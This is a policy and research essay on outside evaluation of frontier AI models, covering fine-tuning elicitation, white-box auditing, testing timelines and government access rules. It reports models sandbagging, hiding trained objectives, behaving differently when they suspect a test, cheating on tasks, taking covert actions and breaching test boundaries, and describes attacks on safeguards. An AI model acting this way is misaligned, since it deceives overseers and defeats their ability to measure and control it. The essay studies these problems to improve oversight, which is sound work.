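These results would matter less for a model with private weights if fine-tuning showed only what someone could do by retraining it. Che and colleagues therefore tested whether attacks on a model's internals also predict what prompts can do. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. When the UK AI Security Institute tried a private prompt attack that most of the researchers had never seen, fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gives evaluators a fairly cautious estimate of what some future prompt might bring out, although the five exceptions show that a prompt can sometimes bring out more.

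Milder tampering, such as deleting some weights, disturbing activations or training on unrelated text, was better at ranking the models by how easily prompts would break them. But adding tampering results to those from four other prompt attacks only modestly improved predictions of the worst prompt attack, raising their correlation with the real results from 0.77 to 0.83. All of these findings come from one small family of models.

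### What strong elicitation costs a developer

In all these experiments, fine-tuning removed something that was holding the model back. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer's attempt to make a real model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI's researchers did this before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, because the release would let anyone retrain the model.

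In biology, scores rose a great deal. On one set of long questions about making biological weapons, the ordinary model scored zero because it refused every question, while the retrained model scored above the experts' roughly 20 percent. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. Most of the gain came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser, so an outside evaluator with a helpful-only model and a browser would probably have found most of it without fine-tuning access.

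The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. After the researchers trained it on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. It never succeeded in larger simulated networks without hints, either before or after the training. The training couldn't help by removing refusals, because the original model hadn't refused these tasks. Browsing helped with a puzzle only 4 percent of the time, and three other elicitation methods each added at most four points.

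Retrying was more promising. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that 367 attempts per puzzle would raise the success rate to 75 percent. A black-box tester can make that many attempts, although an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live network probably can't.

So the gain from fine-tuning can be about 40 points or almost nothing, depending mainly on whether something is suppressing the ability. Evaluators usually don't know in advance whether that is the case, so they have a good reason to try fine-tuning.

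The resources needed vary just as widely. Undoing unlearning took 16 training steps on a small model. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, though they don't report what they spent. They had OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software, private biology questions written with a specialist firm, and a second model to plant errors in laboratory procedures for the first one to find. Few outside evaluators have anything comparable. Even so, Wallace and colleagues say they may not have reached the model's maximum capability, because their training dataset was small and their agent software was simple.

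The hacking result may not carry over to newer models. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from managing its time badly, mishandling its tools and giving up on promising approaches, which have little to do with hacking. A model that is better at long tasks might gain more from the same training.

### What looking inside adds

White-box methods have a weaker record so far. In the sandbagging game, the blue team trained probes to detect deception from a model's activations. The probes gave the best evidence of the first phase, with Cedar scoring high repeatedly. But they also responded to Baobab's double negatives, and the team couldn't tell this false alarm from real deception. The probes were useless for Oak. The team wasn't sure what the probes were measuring, so it mostly ignored them, including their correct results for Cedar.

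These probes produced both false positives and false negatives, although Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces both, which may be true of access in general. After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried more white-box methods, such as adding random noise to the weights to disrupt the sandbagging. Noise sometimes raised Cedar's scores, but often when the password had already unlocked the model, so a higher score was weak evidence of sandbagging.

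The best-known success for deep access is an experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a secret aim. Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores answers roughly as a person would. The researchers wrote fake documents describing 52 odd biases in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained Claude to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. Claude began to exploit the other five without being trained to, apparently because it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

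Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Some could use sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's activations into many separate patterns, each ideally matching one recognisable topic.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
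| 4 | Black-box access only | More than 70 | No |

Team 3 succeeded without using the weights, so this result is not clear evidence for white-box access. The team wrote the openings of the model's replies, using phrases that prompted it to mention its secrets, noticed references to reward models, and searched the training data for those words. All three successful teams used the training data, in which about one document in 10,000 described the fake preferences.

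Even Team 1's quick success with a sparse autoencoder had a simpler explanation. Marks and colleagues later entered that team's prompt into an ordinary search by meaning, which didn't use the audited model, and one of the fake documents ranked 20th. Sparse autoencoders worked in some cases where the search failed, such as when the auditor started from an example of the odd behaviour instead of a description of it. Marks and colleagues concluded that the tools could help in principle, but that they couldn't tell from their experiment how much the tools help in practice.

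The data helped partly by letting teams rule out explanations. Team 4 noticed plenty of strange behaviour but couldn't exclude the possibility that someone had trained the model to do each strange thing separately, which the other teams could check. The comparison isn't entirely fair to black-box access, however, because Team 4 came from outside Anthropic and had a day less for the second stage, and the training data spelled out the secret, which would rarely happen with a real model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have since released a copy of the model for others to study, but they didn't repeat the contest between teams.

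A test with four teams and one model can't settle much. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *AuditBench* by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. They made 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

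With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0 percent. A helper model wrote many varied text fragments, and the audited model continued them outside the usual chat format, where it was more likely to reveal its secrets. The two next-best tools were also black-box and reached 53.2 and 51.6 percent.

White-box tools helped with the easiest group of models, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with tougher training against confessing, they made the agent slightly worse. One tool pushed the model's activations towards honesty and cut the success rate to 22.3 percent, because the models confessed to things they hadn't done and the agent investigated those false confessions. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind added more than about two percentage points.

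The agent also didn't always use its tools well. When it had to write its own text for the model to continue, it never tried the method in two-thirds of the runs where it could, and it did no better than with chat alone. White-box tools produce even more output that someone has to interpret. Haiku was a small model with a limited budget, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that better agents may get more out of such tools.

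"Black-box" access here also goes beyond what an ordinary customer gets, because the best tools needed an interface that accepts raw text instead of chat messages. Some of the gap between 35.5 and 58.0 percent therefore comes from a difference in access, though a developer could easily provide that access.

### When the model knows it is a test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves in a test much as it would elsewhere. That may not hold if the model can tell it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Training that makes a model better at working out its situation also makes it better at noticing when a scenario is artificial.

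Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (May 2026) makes the fullest case that black-box results are harder to trust when models suspect they are being tested. It lists four recent models that speculated in their written reasoning about being in a test: Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. Noticing a test makes the result misleading only if the model acts on what it has noticed.

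Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 partway through a task. Deleting the model's remarks about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions (misbehaviour the model kept hidden) from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. Inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. An evaluator who relied on the original 13.2 percent would have underestimated the problem by almost half.

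This is good evidence that awareness can distort a test, but weaker evidence for white-box access in particular. The researchers had to rewrite the model's reasoning, which an ordinary black-box interface doesn't allow, but they didn't have to look at its activations.

Claude Mythos Preview provides more direct evidence on access to internals. Its written reasoning mentioned being in a test 0.8 percent of the time. When Anthropic's researchers read its activations, they found signs of unspoken awareness of being tested 6.5 percent of the time, about eight times as often. A black-box evaluator who relied on the written reasoning would have missed most of this awareness. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to it in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

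Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this always affects black-box results. That goes beyond the evidence, since 6.5 percent is far from always and suppressing the patterns had a limited effect. Apollo Research would also itself use the access it is asking for. But an evaluator with only black-box access can't check whether a particular result is distorted, and the problem will probably grow as models get better at recognising tests without stating this in their output.

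The o3 experiment measured what a model chooses to do, rather than what it can do. A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts a capability test only if the model deliberately performs badly. Fine-tuning has often worked against this, at least in models that researchers had made to underperform. It can't fix tests of behaviour in the same way, because training a model to act well in a test changes the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. Access to internals therefore seems most valuable for judging whether a model would deceive people or evade their control, and less valuable for judging whether it can design a pathogen.

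### Do models with planted secrets resemble real ones?

The artificial models are probably too easy in some ways, because their secrets come from a short burst of extra training, which tends to leave recognisable traces in the activations. Greenblatt and colleagues checked whether this mattered by locking some very small models from the beginning of their training instead of at the end. These models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but the total was still small.

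In other ways these tests are too hard. Taylor and colleagues let the red team train sandbagging directly into Cedar and Oak, so neither model had to reason about it. A model that decided for itself to underperform might have to work out when and how to do so, and a tester could catch that in its written reasoning. Direct training resembles sandbagging by a dishonest developer more than sandbagging that a model develops on its own.

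The biggest gap is how a real model would respond to fine-tuning. A password-locked model follows a simple rule and does nothing to stop fine-tuning from overriding it. A more capable model might perform well on tasks that look like training and keep sandbagging on the rest. It could also resist reinforcement learning by failing every attempt, which would leave no successes to reward. Nobody has shown that a frontier model does either to hide a dangerous ability, but these experiments couldn't have detected it because the models they tested had no such strategy.

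The case for fine-tuning access is therefore strong when later training has suppressed an ability and the tester has good examples of the right task. This situation is common and includes refusals, failed unlearning and simple sandbagging. The gains from fine-tuning in these cases can determine whether a model appears to be above or below a threshold. The evidence is much thinner for abilities that nobody can demonstrate, and for tasks such as open-ended research, where even judging success is difficult.

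In these experiments, reading activations never uncovered a dangerous ability that fine-tuning had missed. Its clearest contribution was to show that Mythos recognised tests without saying so. The model's own developer made that finding, using access that outside evaluators have rarely had.

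## How much time do outside testers get, and with which version of the model?

An evaluator with permission to fine-tune a model still needs time to do it. In the sandbagging game, the blue team had that permission but ran out of time before training one of the five models. Evaluators also need the right version, because developers keep changing a model until shortly before release. The developer normally decides both how much time evaluators get and which version they test, which is the subject of premise 2 of the asymmetry argument.

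### Time before release

In November 2024, the American and British government testing bodies, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), reported on their joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They described their time with the model only as a "limited period of access" before the release. They expected real users to find more ways to improve the model's performance and get past its safeguards, and thought a longer test with more resources would support firmer conclusions. They tested a pre-deployment version and noted that an updated one might give different results.

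According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report released with the model, UK AISI got access on 22 September 2025, a week before the release. Anthropic also gave access to Apollo Research and acknowledged that both testers had sent their findings on "fairly short notice". Charnock and colleagues put the access at one week in one passage and less than a week in another.

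METR had longer with OpenAI's GPT-5 that summer. It received its first checkpoint four weeks before the release and spent three weeks on the evaluation. OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results, and answered a checklist of other questions. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that those answers made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

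*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists dates like these for many models. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The entries for Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max agree with the original documents, but the list credits a sentence by Charnock and colleagues to a different paper. Entries that rest on this list alone are therefore less certain.

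The other figures below come mainly from METR's reports on GPT-4.5 (METR, 2025), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026), and from a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety. The survey asked companies for the longest access they had given any outside evaluator. A dash means the source doesn't give the detail.

| Model | Evaluator | Time | Access | Version tested | Source |
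|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Feb 2024) | External groups | "A number of weeks" | Black-box | February checkpoint | miclchen |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months, inferred from dates | – | Snapshots from several stages | miclchen |
| o1-preview (Sept 2024) | METR | 6 days | – | – | miclchen |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 2024) | US AISI, UK AISI | "Limited period" | Black-box | Pre-deployment version | US AISI and UK AISI |
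| GPT-4.5 (Feb 2025) | METR | 7 days | – | Earlier checkpoint | METR, miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 2025) | METR | About a week | – | – | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini (Apr 2025) | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | – | – | miclchen |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Unnamed | At most 3 to 5 weeks | Black-box, filters off | Preview version | Future of Life Institute |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Unnamed | Over 5 weeks at most | Up to helpful-only | Released version in the final round | Future of Life Institute |
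| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | Black-box, visible reasoning | At least one early checkpoint | miclchen, METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sept 2025) | UK AISI, Apollo Research | A week or less | Black-box, reasoning visible to Apollo | Pre-release snapshots | Anthropic, Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (Nov 2025) | METR | 2 weeks | Black-box, visible reasoning | Early checkpoint, then a near-final one | METR |
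| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | UK AISI; CAISI, the successor to US AISI | 8 days; one week | – | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | UK AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week | – | – | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 (Apr 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | – | Two pre-release checkpoints | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | – | Black-box, visible reasoning, "railfree" version | Final checkpoint | METR |

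Every named evaluator with a figure in the table worked for three weeks or less. The longer periods are all for testers the sources don't name, so outsiders can't check what those testers did with the time. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 are maximums, and the tester with the most time may not have had the deepest access.

METR's work on GPT-5 came closest to the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. METR received its first checkpoint 20 weekdays before the release and shared preliminary results on the 17th of those days.

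Access has become deeper in some cases since 2024, but these dates don't show that testers are getting more time. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024, and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had eight with GPT-5.5 in 2026. The table is far from complete, since many developers don't disclose how long their testers had, and UK AISI and Apollo Research also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

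### What fits into five working days, and into twenty

US AISI and UK AISI describe how they ran their 2024 test. Staff first ran trial versions on practice tasks and checked the results for problems that might be holding the model back. They then fixed the prompts and test environments, ran the full set of tests, reviewed the results and wrote the report. They found and corrected a few bugs in the test tasks even while reviewing the final results.

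This illustrates roughly how a team might divide five working days, and how it might divide 20. UK AISI had about five working days with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Step | Five-day test | Twenty-day test |
|---|---|---|
| Setup: connecting the model, checking its tools and usage limits | 1 | 2 |
| Adapting tests and agent software to the model | 1 | 5 |
| Running the full set | 1.5 | 3 |
| Reading transcripts and debugging | 0.5 | 4 |
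| Re-running | 0 | 3 |
| Writing up | 1 | 3 |

The five-day team has to rely mostly on tests it already has, gets half a day to find out why the model failed, and can't re-run anything. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build agent software for the specific model, or repeat failed tests.

Preparation makes up for some of this. A team that tested the developer's previous model can keep its software ready and finish the setup in an hour, and with enough computing power it can run hundreds of attempts at once. But the team can't prepare for the new model's quirks, such as repeatedly misusing a tool, because it has to use the model to discover them.

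Losing the debugging step tends to produce false negatives because most faults in a test make success harder. Take the 100 test computers again, with a threshold of 50. Suppose a model could break into 55 of them if everything worked, but faults in the setup make success impossible on 12 percent of the computers. The expected score is

55 × (1 − 0.12) = 48.4

which puts a dangerous model below the threshold. A team with time to read the failed attempts would probably notice that some of them could never have succeeded.

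METR found faults like this when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Some of the model's failures came from tasks that were ambiguous or needed tools the model didn't have. Leaving out seven such tasks raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, an increase of 28 percent. METR warns that leaving them out overcorrects, because it looked for faults only in failed runs.

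Losing the re-runs has a similar effect, because the best score from three setups can't be higher than the best score from twelve that include those three. US AISI and UK AISI also spent much less on each task than it would have cost to pay a person to do it, and said their results might therefore understate the model's ability.

Short tests can also overstate a model's abilities. Models sometimes cheat on a task, for example by finding the hidden answer, and a hurried tester may count this as a success. METR identified 14 cheating runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and marked them as failures; counting them as successes would have raised the model's time horizon to about 3 hours 48 minutes. The choice mattered far more for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR got 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it left those runs out. It didn't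 consider any of these a robust measurement.

A shortage of testing time matters more when a model is close to a threshold. METR tried several corrections to its result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and even the more generous combination gave a time horizon of only 5 hours 15 minutes. METR doubted that models with time horizons below 20 hours could cause the catastrophes it was worried about, so another two weeks of testing would probably not have changed its conclusion.

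Seven months later, some estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were below 20 hours and others were above. METR still concluded that the model was unlikely to fully automate AI research, but it relied on the general trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. An evaluator whose own test is inconclusive may have to rely on the developer's information.

An evaluator can also decline to reach a conclusion. According to miclchen, Apollo Research did this with Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. That is more honest than reporting a weak negative result, but it meant that Anthropic released the model without a formal assessment from Apollo.

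### Too early or too late

A developer's changes can use up a tester's time. According to METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI said the second checkpoint would be the final one. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected it and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

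METR collected its main results after the warning, so it spent most of the first eight days on work it couldn't use as final evidence. It couldn't run OpenAI's own agent software on exactly the same tasks as its main test. It checked only 81 transcripts with visible reasoning for signs of sandbagging and found none, but called this evidence weak.

An early checkpoint is more likely to understate a model's abilities than to overstate them, because further training usually adds ability. Early testing can also make safeguards look weaker than they will be at release, because developers often strengthen them late. UK AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards after six hours of expert work, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before the release in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that UK AISI couldn't properly test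 whether the fix worked in the final configuration.

Transformer treats this as a failure of the system, and the public did have to rely on OpenAI's account of the final result. But the early test gave OpenAI a chance to fix the weakness before anyone could exploit it. A better arrangement would have kept the early test and added a short second one.

Developers sometimes say that the difference between versions doesn't matter. Anthropic compared the released Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the snapshots it had given outside testers, and found no significant differences on the dimensions that it or the testers had studied. This is useful evidence, and Anthropic was in a good position to collect it, but an outsider would need access to both versions to confirm it. Since anyone can test the released model, the developer would only need to keep the old snapshot available.

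Some differences between versions are deliberate. For example, OpenAI gives testers models with lowered safeguards for some cybersecurity evaluations. Those testers also need the public version to judge how well it resists misuse.

Testing the final model avoids the mismatch, but the results may come too late to affect the decision to release it. METR's *Evaluation reports* dates its GPT-4o report 7 August 2024, 12 weeks after the model's launch. METR may have told OpenAI about its findings sooner, but governments and customers who relied on the published report would have learned of them only after millions of people had the model.

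Testers could spend the first weeks developing and debugging their tests on early checkpoints, then run them on the final version. OpenAI did something close to this for GPT-5, giving outside testers both early checkpoints and candidates for the final release. Outsiders can learn more this way than from the same number of days on either version alone, provided the developer waits for the last results before release.

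### Developers' reasons for short access

Release schedules are probably the most important reason. Every day spent testing the final version delays the release, and the company can lose sales and its lead over competitors while it waits. But testing that starts before the final version exists doesn't cause the same delay.

The schedules are also less rigid than this reason suggests. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra over its hacking abilities, according to The Next Web (2026). A developer can postpone a launch when it believes a risk is serious enough, and outside testing is partly meant to catch risks the developer hasn't recognised.

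Developers can also say that a model is still changing. Charnock and colleagues accept that a model may change so much during 20 business days that the tested version no longer resembles the released one, and the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max log supports this. But a change large enough to invalidate an outsider's results would also cast doubt on the developer's own earlier tests. That is a reason to repeat the important tests at the end, but it doesn't justify keeping outsiders away from the earlier versions.

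The amount of staff time that testing takes is harder to judge from outside. Developers have to manage access, answer questions and oversee the testers, and Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate this. Much of the work comes at the start, so a twenty-day test shouldn't take four times as much staff time as a five-day one. Short tests are also disrupted more when the developer's staff are busy. METR sent its list of questions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 5 November and got answers to the most critical ones on 10 November, halfway through its work.

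Testers also need time to set up a test safely. OpenAI reported that two outside partners had found incidents in which models went outside the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity test. Such incidents give testers reason to spend longer isolating the test computers, but a very short testing window encourages them to skip that work.

For some experiments, outsiders can save time by reviewing the developer's work instead of repeating it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one such review, done before the company released the weights of gpt-oss. Over several weeks, OpenAI showed outsiders the methods and results of its attempt to make the model as dangerous as possible. It changed the final fine-tuning process in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations. A review like this can catch a badly designed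 experiment, but the reviewers still depend on the developer's results.

### Risks that begin before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) disputes the assumption in all these arrangements that the danger starts at public release. Someone could steal a model as soon as it exists, and the developer's own employees could misuse it. A model with its own goals could also sabotage research inside the company or try to copy itself elsewhere. A test in the last week before release would come too late to prevent any of this.

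Internal use can begin well before outside testing ends. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5 after many of its employees had started using the model. xAI, by contrast, said its testers had finished with Grok 4 before the company made it widely available to staff. Anthropic's employees used several early snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during late training, while the model's system card describes the versions Anthropic gave outsiders as "late pre-deployment snapshots".

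METR recommends testing for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, along with better forecasting, security and monitoring. It also wants developers to keep testing models before release, since those tests can prevent harm from misuse of the public product. For a risk such as helping amateurs build a weapon, most of the danger probably begins when the public gets access, unless someone steals the model first.

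Developers have partly accepted the argument. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company introduced alignment tests that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before more staff got the model. OpenAI did this after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and the tests were its own. UK AISI suggests testing throughout a model's life, including during training when a model passes the previous best on general benchmarks. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned to assess companies as a whole at regular intervals, which would make its work less dependent on any one release date.

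### Assessing the training run

Earlier testing may also reveal things that are no longer visible in the finished model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) is mainly about scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding its intentions or abilities. Apollo argues that such a model would escape detection only if it were good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning were too obscure to understand. A partly trained version might still lack one of these qualities, so its scheming might be detectable.

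Apollo proposes three types of assessment, which would require increasingly different kinds of cooperation from the developer:

- **Checkpoint tests** look at how versions from different points in training behave. The evaluator can test them directly or send the developer a set of tests to run.
- **Data inspections** examine what the developer trained the model on and what it rewarded. They can show whether training repeatedly rewarded a model for deception, which a separate test can't establish.
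- **Process reviews** examine the developer's record of the problems it noticed during training and how it responded to each.

The case for process reviews is the least obvious. Suppose a developer notices alarming remarks in a model's reasoning, trains it on examples of nicer reasoning, and finds that the remarks disappear. This may be a sensible repair. But if the developer does it 20 times, it has in effect kept adjusting the model until nothing alarming appears, and the final test can't distinguish a model that has improved from one that has stopped showing the problem. An outsider who reviewed the record could at least see how often this happened.

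METR raised a similar concern about OpenAI's models after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's fairly open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection, and it said a traditional test before release couldn't show whether they had.

Evaluators could assess a model while its training continued, so the assessment wouldn't have to delay a release. This answers the objection about schedules better than any plan for testing the final version does. Secrecy is a harder problem, because the evaluators would see some of the developer's most valuable secrets. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with the small amount of data between two checkpoints that behave differently.

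The scientific case for assessing models during training is still uncertain. Apollo says it is very unsure whether scheming is easier to detect then, and nobody has yet found a model in ordinary use that schemes in the persistent way Apollo describes. Apollo also plans to run these assessments itself, so it has an interest in their adoption. They would probably help less in judging whether a model has reached a capability threshold, since a half-trained model is usually weaker than the finished one, though early access would give testers more time to prepare.

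Developers could start by running an evaluator's tests on their own checkpoints, which Apollo thinks they should do right away. This option exposes the fewest secrets, but the developer would choose the checkpoints, run the tests and send back the transcripts, and the evaluator could do little to check that the transcripts came from the right model.

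## What may a government testing body demand?

Developers can decline Apollo's proposals, because nearly all the outside testing described so far depends on their consent. A government could instead pass a law that gives a testing body access without the developer's consent. Such a law would bear directly on premise 2 of the asymmetry argument, that the developer controls when outsiders test a model and which version they get. An evaluator who gets deep access by consent can learn a lot about this year's model but can't insist on the same access to next year's.

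### Access by right and access by consent

A right of access can give an agency control over some decisions but not others. An agency might have a right to a developer's documents but not to the model itself, or a right to query the model but not to fine-tune it. It might even have full white-box access but no power to delay a release. The table compares who makes the main decisions under five current arrangements.

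| Arrangement | Who decides on time | Who decides on version and depth | What follows from a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Developer, up to a 30-day maximum | Developer and agencies, on unpublished terms | No legal penalty |
| UK AI Security Institute | Developer and institute, by agreement | Developer and institute, by agreement | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | European Commission, if the means are "appropriate" | Fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
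| EU code of practice | Developer, with 20 business days as the benchmark | Developer, if access is "appropriate" | Developer has to show compliance with the Act in another way |
| White House accord | Developer and its auditor | Developer and its auditor | No announced penalty |

Relying on consent has some advantages. A developer may show more to a body that can't punish it, and the two sides can change their arrangements without waiting for a legislature. Developers also benefit, as OpenAI did when it got early warning about weak safeguards with GPT-5.5. But a testing body that relies on consent has a reason to avoid annoying the developer, and outsiders can't easily tell whether this has affected what it asks for or publishes.

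### The United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on AI and cybersecurity. Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defends secret government networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

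The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners". These organisations get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* correctly describes the government's 30-day window as coming before release to the trusted partners. People often describe it simply as 30 days before release, as De Mooy (2026) does in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and hospitals on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The window would fall in September, so the government could warn the developer before anyone else had the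 model. The terms of the framework would determine whether the government could keep testing through October.

Thirty days is also the maximum under the American order. Any 30-day period contains 20 to 22 weekdays, so that maximum is about as long as the EU code's benchmark. A developer that offered three working days, as UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6, would still comply with the order.

The order has detailed protections for developers, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property and nondisclosure, but nothing comparable for testers. It does not mention helpful-only models, fine-tuning, visible reasoning or internal test results, although the agencies could have included them in the framework.

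A White House official said in early August that the agencies had finished the framework on time (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). CBS News reported on 10 September that the government still hadn't published it, so outsiders had no way to check the official's claim. The tests that Stanciuc describes measure only hacking ability, so they wouldn't show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

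The order also doesn't let the government block a release. It bars reading section 3 as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. If the NSA found that a model could shut down a power grid, it could tell the developer and try to persuade it to wait. The government might be able to stop the release under another law.

An earlier draft went further, although accounts differ on how far. The Next Web reported that it contained a mandatory 90-day review and gave the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the 90-day review as voluntary. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, saying the draft "could dull America's edge on AI technology". If The Next Web is right, the United States came close to giving the government a right of access, for three times as long as the final order allows.

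#### Who checks the NSA?

The order moves authority away from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to US AISI and the civilian body that had done most of the government's testing. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The agencies running the new process must consult the institute, but the order doesn't name it among the offices that advise the NSA director on which models are covered.

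The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. Liu suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

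Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, which could be a serious problem within a 30-day window, since a one-week review of each test would use up almost a quarter of it. But the research centres could review the benchmark before any model arrived, checking, for example, whether the agent software was good enough or whether some tasks were impossible. That would catch many of the faults that produce false negatives without taking any time from the testers.

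The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer could train its model on published questions, and foreign governments could learn from them which kinds of attack worry the NSA. These reasons apply less to other parts of the framework. The government could publish how long its testers had with the model, whether they could fine-tune it, and which developers had taken part, without revealing any questions.

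This secrecy also makes it less damaging for a developer to refuse. In Hay and Spier's videotape example, the court could hold a missing tape against the defendant because it knew the tape existed. Under the American framework, the public doesn't know where the threshold is, so it can't tell whether a developer withheld a covered model or had none to submit. The agencies may know more, and they could respond by declining to buy the developer's products. But customers, investors and other governments can't draw any conclusion from a refusal they never hear about.

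### The United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute isn't a regulator, and it relies on agreements with developers for access to unreleased models. If a developer stopped cooperating, the institute could ask it to reconsider, publish a complaint, or test the released product like any other customer.

Agreements with developers also can't protect the institute from another government's pressure. In September 2026, the US government reportedly asked developers not to share their models with the British institute first, and in October it reportedly reversed its position. The institute had no legal right to insist on its place in the queue.

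When the release date is fixed, the government that tests second can have much less time. If a developer finishes a model 40 days before launch and gives the Americans the first 30, the British have ten. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time, as US AISI and UK AISI did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but this also requires the developer's agreement.

A British law giving the institute a right of access would solve only part of the problem. Such a right is most useful to a government whose penalties developers take seriously, and most of the developers the institute wants to test are American, with their staff and computers largely outside Britain. If the American government told a company to wait and the British government told it to hand over the model, the company would have to disobey one of them. Britain could threaten fines or restrict sales of the model in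 the UK, but the company might still obey the American government.

### The European Union

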